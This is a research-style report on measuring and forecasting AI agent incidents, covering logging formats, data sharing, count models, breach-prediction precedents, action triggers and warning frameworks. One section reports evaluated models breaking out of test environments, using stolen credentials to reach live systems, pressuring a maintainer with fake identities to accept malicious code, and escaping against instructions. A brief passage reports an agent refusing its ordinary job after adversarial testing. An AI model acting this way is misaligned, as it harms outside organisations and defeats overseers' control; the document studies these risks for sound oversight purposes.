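| What a useful record would show | In this case | In OpenTelemetry's formats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | A coding agent, its version and the model it ran on | Included when available |
| Session | A number that all steps of the task share | Included when available |
| Request | "Delete last year's test records" | Only if the developer turns it on |
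| Tool | `run_query` | Recommended |
| Input to the tool | The command that deleted the live table | Only if the developer turns it on |
| Permissions of the credential | Full administrator rights | No field |
| Approval | The developer approved the command | No field |
| Effect | The company lost its customer records for two hours | No field |

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the text of requests and replies, because it is often sensitive and expensive to store. The log would show only that an agent made a call to `run_query` and that the call ended without an error. For live systems with a lot of data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access rules and putting a reference to it in the log.

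*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes linking agents' logs to the outcome of their work. When agents finish a task, such as a change to a company's code, software would produce a signed statement that links the change to the logs of every session behind it and names an accountable person. The signature would show whether anyone had altered the statement since it was signed, but not whether the statement was complete or true, and it wouldn't stop someone from deleting it. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they describe a design rather than a system in operation.

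The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, is developing an AI Risk Observatory through its AI security foundation that would gather data from many organisations. *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (Reavis, 2026) calls the observatory "an architectural vision" with four pillars: observe, classify, coordinate and influence. Its planned parts include scanners for models, MCP servers and repositories for the OpenClaw agent; leaderboards that rank the results; and a system that takes in telemetry and makes forecasts.

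The foundation is registered to issue CVE identifiers and already had a scoring platform called RiskRubric. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), a second version of the scoring method was due later that year, with the consultancy Deloitte Italy and two AI security companies as partners. But Reavis reports no forecasts, and doesn't specify who would supply the telemetry for them or what each record would contain.

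An observatory could start with far less than full logs. Each company could file monthly counts of tool calls, irreversible actions and losses. Suppose a company reports 2 million tool calls, of which 16,000 were irreversible and 12 of those caused a loss. The loss rate is

$$\frac{12}{16{,}000} = 7.5 \text{ per } 10{,}000 \text{ irreversible actions}$$

If losses from irreversible actions rise from 12 one month to 18 the next, while the number of those actions rises from 16,000 to 24,000, the loss rate hasn't changed. An incident database would show only that losses had risen by half. To calculate the rate, companies would first have to agree on which actions count as irreversible, and they would still miss losses that nobody noticed.

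### Distortions that the sources share

Many of the available figures come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they measure. The data can still be sound, and these companies are often the only ones with access to it. Bias is more likely to come from what they choose to measure and publish. A company that sells a scanner has little reason to pay for a study of whether the flaws it finds ever lead to harm, or to publicize a year in which those flaws became rarer, though GitGuardian did publish the fall in Claude Code's leak rate. Vendors would be more convincing if they fixed their methods and publication dates in advance and let outsiders rerun the analysis.

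Definitions also change between versions. OpenTelemetry replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37 of its formats, according to Greptime (2026). An analyst who kept counting the old field would have seen apparent AI use fall towards zero as companies upgraded. Version 1.41 split the record of an agent run into one type for remote agents and another for agents inside the same program. If 600 of a company's 1,000 runs are remote, a count of only the remote type would drop by 40% after the upgrade.

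More changes to these formats seem likely. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Analysts can keep figures comparable across a change by applying both the old and new definitions for a few months. If they count 1,000 runs under the old definition and 1,250 under the new one in the same month, they can multiply the earlier figures by 1.25, provided the ratio stays stable.

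Many of the most careful measurements were made only once. Sohail, for example, describes remote servers at a single point in time. A later survey by another team can't be combined with Sohail's to measure a trend if it draws its servers from a different list. Paying someone to rerun an existing scan every quarter with the same code would probably help forecasters more than a new survey.

An indicator can also become unreliable once people know they will be judged by it (Goodhart's law). Suppose a leaderboard ranks MCP servers by how many flaws a scanner finds in their tools. A developer can climb the ranking by fixing the flaws, or by putting the tools behind a login so the scanner can't inspect them. In Sohail's sample, the scanner could inspect only seven of the 76 reachable servers. It rated all seven safe, which is very little evidence about the other 69.

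Requiring a login is good security, so it would be a mistake to penalise operators for hiding their tools behind one. Sohail proposes a public log where operators would record every version of their tool definitions, so that outsiders could inspect the tools without being able to use them. An operator could still leave a tool out of the log unless agents refused to call unlisted tools.

Safety tests can have a similar problem. Reavis reports that after repeated adversarial testing, one of the foundation's agents refused to post to a community platform, which was its main job and which it had done for weeks. A score that counted only harmful actions would have improved. (Reavis gives few details, and this is a single agent.)

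Incident counts are especially easy to manipulate, because a company can improve its count by reporting fewer incidents. If a regulator ranked companies by reported incidents, the most honest ones could rank worst. Unannounced audits of a random sample of logs would make hiding incidents riskier.

### Whether companies should have to share

Trout and colleagues argue that voluntary sharing won't be enough. AI developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, and insurers have tended to guard data that might help them set better prices. Some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from more data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the company running an agent pays for better logs,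 while much of the harm from poor ones falls on its customers and on strangers.

Current laws give outsiders little usable information, because companies send their incident reports to the authorities. The EU AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger, and New York has adopted California's definition of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU also relies too heavily on reports made before a product goes on sale and needs continuing information about agents in use. In the United States, a planned centre for sharing information about AI threats appears to have stalled, according to Trout and colleagues.

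Basic logging can take little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes two developers who set up logs for their company's AI features in about 32 person-hours. Sharing those logs would take more work, because someone would have to remove personal and confidential material first.

Privacy is probably the strongest objection to compulsory sharing. Agents read emails, medical records and passwords, and their logs can contain all of these. Removing names is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Logs can also reveal trade secrets, such as the instructions and sequence of tools that make a product work. If attackers obtained the shared data, they could choose targets from a list of servers without logins, or copy prompt injections that had worked. A badly designed duty to share could also lead companies to log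 less so that they have less to hand over.

Monthly totals avoid most of the privacy problem, especially if the publisher withholds very small counts that could identify a victim. They help little in explaining why an incident happened. For that, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends combining anonymised transcripts with restricted access for independent evaluators. The proposal is mainly about tests of agents, and logs from real customers would need stricter protection. Publishing details of attacks after a delay would give companies time to fix the flaws, as embargoes on software vulnerabilities do, but it would also reduce the warning time.

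NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports of near misses and other safety problems in aviation, and protects the identity of the people who send them. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

A narrow duty on large agent platforms would be the easiest to defend. They would publish monthly counts of tool calls and irreversible actions, report severe incidents to a public body that releases anonymised summaries, and keep detailed logs for investigators. This would give forecasters the usage figures they most need without making customers' prompts public. The counts would still miss agents that run on a company's own machines with freely downloadable models, because no outside platform receives their logs.

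## Building a forecast from the indicators and testing it

A forecast turns indicator readings into a probability, such as a 16% chance that agents will cause a large data loss next month. Epidemiologists and insurers have worked out most of the methods this requires. But no published study appears to have tested whether any indicator from agent software improves forecasts of later agent incidents. Researchers have run similar tests for ordinary company breaches, with some success.

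### From an alarm to a probability

A forecast needs a question that later events can settle. The question has to specify the population, exposure, harm and period, and the source used to decide the answer.

Suppose we want to forecast whether agents will cause a large incident next month, meaning data losses at ten or more companies from a single cause. If 5% of past months had such an incident, our forecast starts at this base rate of 5% and stays there until we have other information.

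Now add an indicator that either raises an alarm at the start of a month or stays silent. In the past it raised an alarm before 70% of the months with a large incident (its hit rate) and before 20% of the months without one (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 months, 50 would have a large incident, and 35 of those would follow an alarm. The other 950 months would bring 190 false alarms. So 35 of the 225 alarms would be right:

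$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.05}{0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16$$

An alarm raises the probability from 5% to 16%, but about five alarms in six are false. Without an alarm, the probability drops to about 2%.

A second alarm raises the probability from 16% to 39% if its indicator has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first and the two indicators' errors are unrelated. But if both alarms went off because MCP had grown, as could happen with counts of servers without a login and of leaked keys, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 16%.

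The hit rate and false-alarm rate have to be estimated from past data, and there is little of it for agents. At a base rate of 5% per month, two years of data would include about one month with a large incident, and one case is not enough to estimate a hit rate.

### A model for counts

An alarm also throws information away, because a reading just over the threshold counts the same as an extreme one. A count model uses the reading itself and predicts a number of incidents:

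$$\log \mu_t = \log U_t + \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_{t-1}$$

- *μ* is the expected number of incidents in month *t*.
- *U* is usage volume in that month, for example in millions of agent tasks. Statisticians call this term an offset. It makes expected incidents double when usage doubles.
- *β₀* sets the base rate. Raising *e* to this power gives the number of incidents per million tasks when the indicator is at its average.
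- *X* is the indicator's reading one month earlier, measured in standard deviations above or below its average.
- *β₁* is the strength of the link between the indicator and later incidents. The model estimates it from past months, and a value of zero would mean that the indicator doesn't help.

The logarithm keeps the expected number above zero and lets the effects multiply. The model can include other indicators, or last month's incidents, as extra terms.

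In an invented example, agents carried out 240 million tasks last year and caused 24 incidents, or 0.1 per million tasks. The forecaster expects 30 million tasks next month, which would cause three incidents at that rate. The indicator is one standard deviation above its average and *β₁* is 0.29, so the expected number of incidents rises by a factor of about 1.34, from three to about four.

A company that wants to know how bad the month could get needs a probability. The Poisson distribution supplies one if incidents happen independently of each other:

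$$P(N = n) = \frac{e^{-\mu} \mu^n}{n!}$$

With four expected incidents, the chance of eight or more is 5%.

Agent incidents probably aren't independent, though. A malicious package or a faulty update can hit many companies in the same week, and most deployments depend on the same three model providers. Editing also creates clusters in the data. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns that its additions for May to July 2026 include a concentrated batch from Kosovo because of how its editors worked, so the batch isn't evidence that harm was common there.

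The negative binomial distribution allows for clustering. In a Poisson model the variance, a measure of how widely counts scatter, equals the expected number. The negative binomial adds a term:

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

If *α* is 0.5, the variance in the example rises from 4 to 12, and the chance of eight or more incidents in a month rises from 5% to 14%. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that incidents were independent would understate that chance by almost two thirds.

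The forecast also depends on the estimate of usage. A measure that is always too low by the same factor does no damage, because the error cancels out: if agents really carried out three times as many tasks in every month, the true rate per task would be a third as high and the forecast would stay the same. An error in the growth of usage doesn't cancel. The measures described earlier disagree badly on growth, and even an error of a factor of two matters:

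| Next month's usage | Expected incidents | Chance of eight or more, independent incidents | Chance of eight or more, clustered incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | 2 | 0.1% | 2% |
| As forecast | 4 | 5% | 14% |
| Twice the forecast | 8 | 55% | 44% |

A forecast should average over these possibilities. Mengesha and colleagues do this by giving each estimate of harm and usage a range, drawing many random values from the ranges, and counting how often each conclusion results. They give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree on a range. Giving no estimate may be the right choice for some kinds of agent incident at present.

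### Attempts to model AI incidents

Nobody seems to have fitted a model like this to agent incidents. The closest public attempt is about deepfakes, where the data have similar faults. Abraham and colleagues modelled 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. Because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, they used GitHub stars for eight open-source deepfake tools as a proxy for usage, halving each star's weight every two years. They also included Google searches for "deepfake" to allow for public attention, and a time trend. Their correction for late reports multiplied the newest month's count by up to five.

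The incidents were too clustered for a Poisson model. In a negative binomial model, which allows for clustering, an increase of one standard deviation in searches went with 88% more incidents. That would be a large effect of publicity on reporting, but chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in eight.

After the adjustments, Abraham and colleagues date a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. But the method found this break by searching the whole series up to 2025. In April 2022, a forecaster would have had only one or two high readings and no way of knowing that they would last. Someone would have to rerun the model month by month, using only the data available at the time, to find out when it would first have given a warning. The date also depends on the settings. A robustness check with the same two-year half-life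 for GitHub stars put the break in September 2021.

Three standard forecasting methods, applied to the same deepfake counts, gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the year after September 2025. The lowest forecast assumes that incidents have peaked, the middle one that they have levelled off, and the highest that they will keep growing. The 95% ranges around the lowest and highest (0 to 6 and 12 to 21) don't overlap, so at least one of those ranges must be far too narrow. The three forecasts average 9.3 a month, well below the 13.2 a month recorded from February to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues report how well the models fit past data but no test on later months. The forecast year is now over, so anyone could check all three forecasts against the incidents recorded since.

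The choice of distribution matters when forecasting incident counts. For self-driving cars, one method gave a forecast of 0.8 incidents a month with a range from −0.9 to 2.5, although a count can't be negative. A Poisson model avoids negative values, and it fitted the self-driving data about as well as a negative binomial model because incidents were few and showed little clustering. Recorded harmful incidents involving agents are nearly as sparse.

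Abraham and colleagues also checked whether news-based data could at least identify the stage a risk has reached. They sorted months into six phases, such as rare, rapidly expanding, or common but under control, first using the AI Incident Database and then using the crash reports that California requires. The two versions agreed in 15% of months, against about 10% expected by chance. They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with models as one input. In their demonstration, experts reading the incident reports identified the arrival and departure of the robotaxi company Cruise. But they already knew that history, so the result is weak evidence of how well a panel would judge an unfamiliar risk.

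### What insurers would need

To set prices, insurers need a rate of incidents per unit of use. Trout and colleagues compare an index of incidents with an index of usage for the most advanced AI systems, and test how the ratio changes when they leave out one or two of the components. This check can show that a trend depends on a single source, but it can't remove a bias that all the sources share, such as growing press interest.

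Ordinary insurance models learn from past claims, so they probably won't keep up with agents. The length of task that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, which is about eightfold growth in a year. At that pace, last year's claims come from much less capable agents doing different work.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance tests in place of some of the missing claims data. Scores are available as soon as a new model is, before it has caused any losses. But an insurer would still have to show that agents with better scores cost less in claims, and that link is untested for scores, as it is for every other indicator.

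### A projection to 2030

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projected the number of AI incidents and hazards of all kinds in the OECD's monitor. Its data run from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count was about 20 at the start, passed 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

They used exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than old ones. In its simplest form,

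$$s_t = a x_t + (1 - a) s_{t-1}$$

where *x* is the newest count, *s* is the smoothed level and *a* sets how fast old data fade. With *a* at 0.3, a smoothed level of 500 and a new count of 600 give 530. Other versions smooth the monthly growth too and extend it into the future. The method needs no measure of usage and no theory of why incidents happen, which makes it quick to apply and blind to anything that hasn't yet affected the counts.

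Cebrian and colleagues give three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 a month if adoption goes unchecked, about 1,000 with moderate growth, and fewer than at the time of the study under strong regulation.

The monitor may already be close to the middle figure. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 5 December 2026. A version whose newest visible entry was from 2 December had about 19,565, according to the OECD. That is 95 more in roughly three days, or about 950 a month. Three days is a very short sample, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives an average of 30 a day, which comes to about 900 a month. (A table on the same page gives around ten a day.)

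This doesn't mean the middle scenario has come true four years early. In November 2024, the month after the projection's data end, the OECD began using language models instead of older machine-learning software to decide what counts as an incident or hazard. It has also been reclassifying older records, so the series Cebrian and colleagues used may have changed. A fair test would refit their method to the reclassified records up to October 2024 and compare the resulting projection with the records since then.

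Even then, the three scenarios together could hardly be proved wrong, because they cover everything from decline to rapid growth and have no probabilities attached. If Cebrian and colleagues had given the middle scenario a 60% chance, readers could use later counts to judge whether that confidence was justified.

The choice of denominator can also reverse the trend. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. Using shares corrects for overall growth in AI news, but a theme's share can fall because journalists have found something newer to write about.

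### How outsiders predicted company breaches

The best precedent for a forecast of agent risk comes from ordinary computer security. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what outsiders could observe about their networks.

The machine-learning model used 258 measurements for each organisation. Five were signs of poor management, such as the share of the organisation's secure websites without a valid certificate. Another 180 were daily readings of spam, phishing and scanning from its network over two months. Another 72 summarised those readings, for example by how long each bad spell lasted, and the last was the organisation's size.

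The outcomes were more than 1,000 incident reports from three public databases. Liu and colleagues trained the model on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones. For the largest database, they trained on August to December 2013 and tested on 2014. Researchers often split data at random, which would have let the model learn from an incident in June to "predict" one in March.

The model flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident. At a threshold chosen for illustration, it would have flagged four of the five largest breaches of 2014 and narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target.

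Signs of poor management were the weakest group of measurements when used alone, but they improved the forecast most when added to the other groups. The strongest group alone was the summaries of malicious activity. Within it, the length and frequency of periods of high activity mattered more than how high the activity rose. Liu and colleagues think length and frequency reflect how quickly an organisation notices and fixes problems, and that this speed changes slowly.

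Most agent indicators resemble the weakest group because they describe a setup at one moment, such as the share of servers without a login or with excessive permissions. The result suggests that researchers should also measure how long owners take to fix problems, such as how many days a leaked key keeps working or how long a server stays open after someone warns its owner. GitGuardian's retests of old keys come close to this, but they don't follow individual companies.

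When victims are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The study's list had about 2.6 million network owners and fewer than 1,000 victims. If the model had rated all of them, it would have flagged about 900 victims and 260,000 others, so roughly one flag in 290 would have pointed to a reported incident. Unreported breaches would improve that ratio by an unknown amount. Liu and colleagues warn against judging such a model by its overall accuracy, because victims are so rare that a model that labelled every organisation safe would be right more than 99% of the time and find no victims.

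The test had weaknesses that a study of agents should avoid. When a hacked website ran on a hosting company's network, the researchers often had to label the whole host as the victim, and the same would happen with MCP servers on shared platforms. They also reported the best thresholds after seeing the test results. In the main test, they measured victims shortly before each incident but all non-victims at the start of the test period, so the model could have picked up changes over the year that affected everyone. This last problem is less worrying because the results held up in a second test, which measured both groups at the same time and predicted up to a year ahead.

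Insurance claims have since provided better outcome data, because companies have a financial reason to report a loss to their insurer. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' claims and notifications from 2018 to 2021 with ratings from Bitsight, which scores companies' security from the outside. The overall rating and 13 of its components had a statistically significant correlation with incidents.

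The study used rank-biserial correlation, according to Bitsight's *These 14 cybersecurity analytics can help you make better cyber insurance decisions*. This measure compares each company that had an incident with each company that didn't. If the company with the incident has the worse rating in 60% of pairs and the better one in 40%, the correlation is 0.2. In a large sample, even a correlation this weak can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show how many breaches the ratings would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

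Other companies report similar work. SecurityScorecard's *7 factors that drive cyber risk* names the seven parts of its ratings that best predicted a breach in insurance data. Gallagher Re (2022), a reinsurance broker, describes a model that uses 18 months of claims, company details and outside security ratings to predict how often companies will make a claim. All three companies have a commercial interest in these results, since Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell the ratings and Gallagher Re's model is its own product. Still, the evidence makes it plausible that outside measurements could also predict some agent incidents, particularly break-ins through exposed servers.

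### Testing an agent indicator

A fair test starts with a prediction published before the forecast period begins. The prediction should specify the indicator, the formula, the outcome and how long to wait for late reports. Otherwise, a researcher can try many indicators and report only the one that worked. If someone tests 20 useless indicators and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

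Researchers can sometimes test a forecast without waiting years, by fitting the model to data up to the end of 2025, say, and predicting each month of 2026 in turn. They must use the data as they stood at the time, without later revisions. They should also have chosen the indicator before looking at the 2026 data, which is hard to prove.

A forecast that uses the indicator also has to be more accurate than a simpler one based only on past incidents and usage. For the count model, a fair test scores the full formula and the same formula without *X* on the same later months.

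A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster says 16% and an incident follows, the score for that month is about 0.71, compared with 0.90 for someone who always says 5%. If nothing happens, the forecaster scores about 0.02 and the other person 0.0025.

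In the long run, always forecasting 5% would score 0.0475, and forecasts based on the alarm described earlier would score about 0.0443. The improvement is only 7%, even though the alarm triples the probability, because most months are quiet and both forecasts do well in them. Clearly distinguishing a gap this small from chance would take more than 500 months, or over 40 years.

The breach studies avoid this problem by following many organisations instead of one long series. If 1% of companies lose data to an agent each year, following 10,000 companies for one year gives about 100 cases. That is enough to estimate a hit rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points, compared with about 28 points for ten cases. However, the companies' losses are not fully independent. If one faulty update caused 60 of the 100 cases, the study would contain much less evidence than one with 100 independent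 cases.

No indicator in the earlier sections has passed a test like this for agent-driven incidents. Exploit prediction scoring comes closest, but it covers software in general and predicts attacks rather than harm. Some of the others may work too, but nobody has yet checked them against later incidents.

How long owners take to fix known problems would be a good first indicator to test, given what worked in 2015. Researchers could record in January which companies have a working key in public agent files or a server that lets strangers run its tools, then check again each month. After a year, they could compare reported losses at companies that fixed the problem within a week, companies that took longer, and similar companies that never had it. They would have to separate agent-driven losses from ordinary theft with the same key.

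### The evaluation incidents of July and August 2026

Even a well-tested indicator could miss the incidents that matter most. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models under evaluation had acted on real outside systems without authorisation. According to IST, a think tank that studies security and technology, the cases were as follows:

- OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached a live database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.
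- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached the internet, gaining access to the live systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it on.
- The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its own security tests. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

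Probably no public count of agent software could have warned of these events. Scans and registries cover tools that outsiders can reach or install, whereas these models ran in private test environments. The OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw, so it had no identifier to count or score. They also used stolen credentials. Fewer exposed keys might have limited how far they got, but the number of leaked keys on GitHub would have been the same without the incident. Posts on X gave no warning either. In June, the month before the disclosures, the Loss of Control Observatory counted about half as many cases as in the month to 12 March.

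According to IST, in all the cases some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the runs in real time, and the models had some route to the internet. These are facts about how the organisations ran their tests, and outsiders had no regular data on any of them.

The most useful public sign was about the models themselves. As Trout and colleagues recount, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability of a serious incident after that, though the announcement included no information about how well anyone's test environments would contain such a model. IST had also run exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company and published a warning framework in February 2026. IST anticipated this kind of event but gave no probability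 or date, so its work cannot be scored as a forecast.

These cases would also have been awkward to score. Anthropic's first incident happened in April but became public only in July. Forecasters would also have had to decide in advance whether unauthorised access alone counts as real harm.

The companies had better warning signs. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. In a related case, one of its internal models spent about an hour finding a way out of its environment to post results publicly, against an explicit instruction. A company can count near misses like these per run. Anthropic's review gives a first rate of this kind for successful cases, about 4 per 100,000 runs.

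If the companies published such a rate for every new model, including failed attempts, outsiders could see it rise before an attempt succeeded. The companies would need to use the same tasks each time, because IST found that difficult tasks seem to make this behaviour more likely. Otherwise, a company that gave its models harder tests would report a rising rate even if the models had not become more likely to try to break out on a given task.

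## Using indicators to trigger action by companies and governments

An indicator can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it in time. Companies and governments can make that more likely by setting triggers, which are rules fixed in advance that a certain reading requires a certain action. The US government already has a trigger for software flaws that attackers are using, with repair deadlines as short as three days. AI laws contain few such triggers for agents, since their reporting duties mostly begin after serious harm.

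### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a platform that hosts MCP servers wants protection against malicious releases like the ones TeamPCP made of the LiteLLM gateway. The platform normally installs new versions of packages automatically. It could adopt this rule:

- Indicator: the number of malicious releases that security companies report in a week among the 1,000 most-installed server packages
- Threshold: two or more
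- Who checks: the engineer on duty, every morning
- Action: hold back automatic updates until scanners have examined them
- Deadline: four hours after the engineer sees the count
- Standing down: resume normal updates after 30 days without another report, or at once if the reports turn out to be wrong

The deadline has to match how quickly the threat can do harm. A malicious release may be online for only a few hours, so a one-week deadline would be useless. The rule for standing down matters because updates also contain security fixes, so delaying them too long creates a new risk.

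Deciding when to end the action is hard, because a month without incidents could mean either that the danger has passed or that the action is working. Acting on the indicator also makes it harder to test later. If holding back updates prevents an incident, the warning looks like a false alarm. The platform could reduce this problem by holding back updates for a random half of its customers and comparing how many incidents each half has, if the danger is small enough to make that acceptable.

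### When acting is worth the cost

The threshold should depend on what the action costs. Acting costs *C* whether or not an incident would have followed. Not acting costs nothing if the month stays quiet, but an incident causes a loss *L* that the action would have prevented. If the probability of an incident is *p*, not acting costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

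Suppose that holding back updates for a month costs the platform and its customers $200,000 and would prevent a $2.5 million loss if a large incident occurred. Holding back updates is then worthwhile when the probability of a large incident that month is above 8%. With the invented alarm from the forecasting example, that probability is 5% in an average month, 16% after an alarm and 2% without one. The platform should therefore hold back updates only after an alarm.

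Acting only when there is an alarm saves the platform money, even though most alarms are false. The platform loses an average of $125,000 a month if it never acts and pays $200,000 a month if it always acts. Following the alarm costs an average of $82,500 a month, because the platform pays $200,000 in the 22.5% of months with an alarm and loses $2.5 million in the 1.5% of months with an incident but no alarm.

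The alarm is useful only if holding back updates costs between about $50,000 and $390,000 a month. If it costs less, the platform should do it all the time, and if it costs more, even an alarm wouldn't justify it. Holding back updates also has to prevent enough of the loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold for acting would double to 16%. The probability after an alarm is 15.6% before rounding, slightly below that threshold, so the platform should do nothing.

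Actions that are easy to reverse can rest on weaker evidence. Suppose the platform can find out within three days whether an alarm was false, and resume updates if it was. A false alarm then costs about $20,000, so acting is worthwhile at any probability above 0.9%. A forecaster could overestimate the risk several times over and the platform would still be right to act.

Bans and pauses can require stronger evidence than these alarms provide. If suspending all agents with access to live databases for a month would cost $500 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion, the probability of that loss would have to be above 50% to justify the suspension. Even two independent alarms of the kind described, which together raise the probability to 39%, wouldn't be enough. Some of the cost could also continue after the suspension ended, because customers and staff may have gone elsewhere.

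Expensive action can still be worthwhile under the formula if the possible loss is enormous. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control over AI a national priority. At 5%, an action is worthwhile if it costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would prevent. Better monitoring easily meets that test, but whether a long pause does depends on estimates of *p* and *L* that nobody can make with much confidence.

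### IST's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote for IST, and their method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, US analysts listed the preparations that would come before an attack, such as moving forces, and then watched for them. An indicator in this sense is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence of it. The framework has seven indicators:

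- scheming, which means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users
- deception, which means systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as getting into systems that are off limits
- goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but was not the intended one
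- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

Evidence of these behaviours feeds into six levels. ("Production" means real use, as opposed to testing.)

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; behaviour in real use is still sporadic |
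| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in one system or context; sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is widespread; a system has pursued the wrong goals on its own, with cascading effects |

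In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. In August, IST judged that the unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models under evaluation had reached Level 2. It reasoned that the models had affected real systems and that all the cases involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

The same events could support other levels. All of them began in controlled evaluations, which suggests Level 1. But IST found two indicators together in the OpenAI case, which is a criterion for Level 3, and three in the most serious case at the UK AI Security Institute, which is a criterion for Level 4. The framework joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a level requires. IST also treated Level 2 as requiring both a move into production and several cases of the same indicator, whereas the February table requires only one of these.

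Words such as "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread" have no numerical thresholds. As agent use grows, the same failure rate will produce more incidents, so the level could rise even if agents become no harder to control. The term "indication" is also broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include insecure code from AI coding assistants as an example of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. If ordinary bugs count as indications, Level 3 had arguably been reached before the framework was published.

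The levels also lack the set actions, the deadlines and the rule for moving back down that a trigger needs. In its August analysis, IST asks policymakers and companies to pay attention and lists questions for them, such as who else was affected. The framework could become a trigger if a government or an AI company tied an action to each level, for example an outside review within 30 days of reaching Level 3. It would then need much sharper definitions, because companies would have a reason to dispute every judgement.

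### Repair deadlines for exploited flaws

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is a working trigger for government action. When CISA created it in 2021, it told federal civilian agencies to repair each listed flaw by a set date. CISA updated the system in June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack (CISA, 2026).

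The deadline now depends on four questions. Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can outsiders reach the affected system? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would it give the attacker full control of the system or only partial control? According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes answers to all of these for every identified flaw except whether outsiders can reach the system, which each agency has to determine for itself. The deadlines below come from Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*:

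| Type of attack | Public system, listed flaw | Public system, unlisted flaw | Internal system, listed flaw | Internal system, unlisted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, full control | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, full control | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
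| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |

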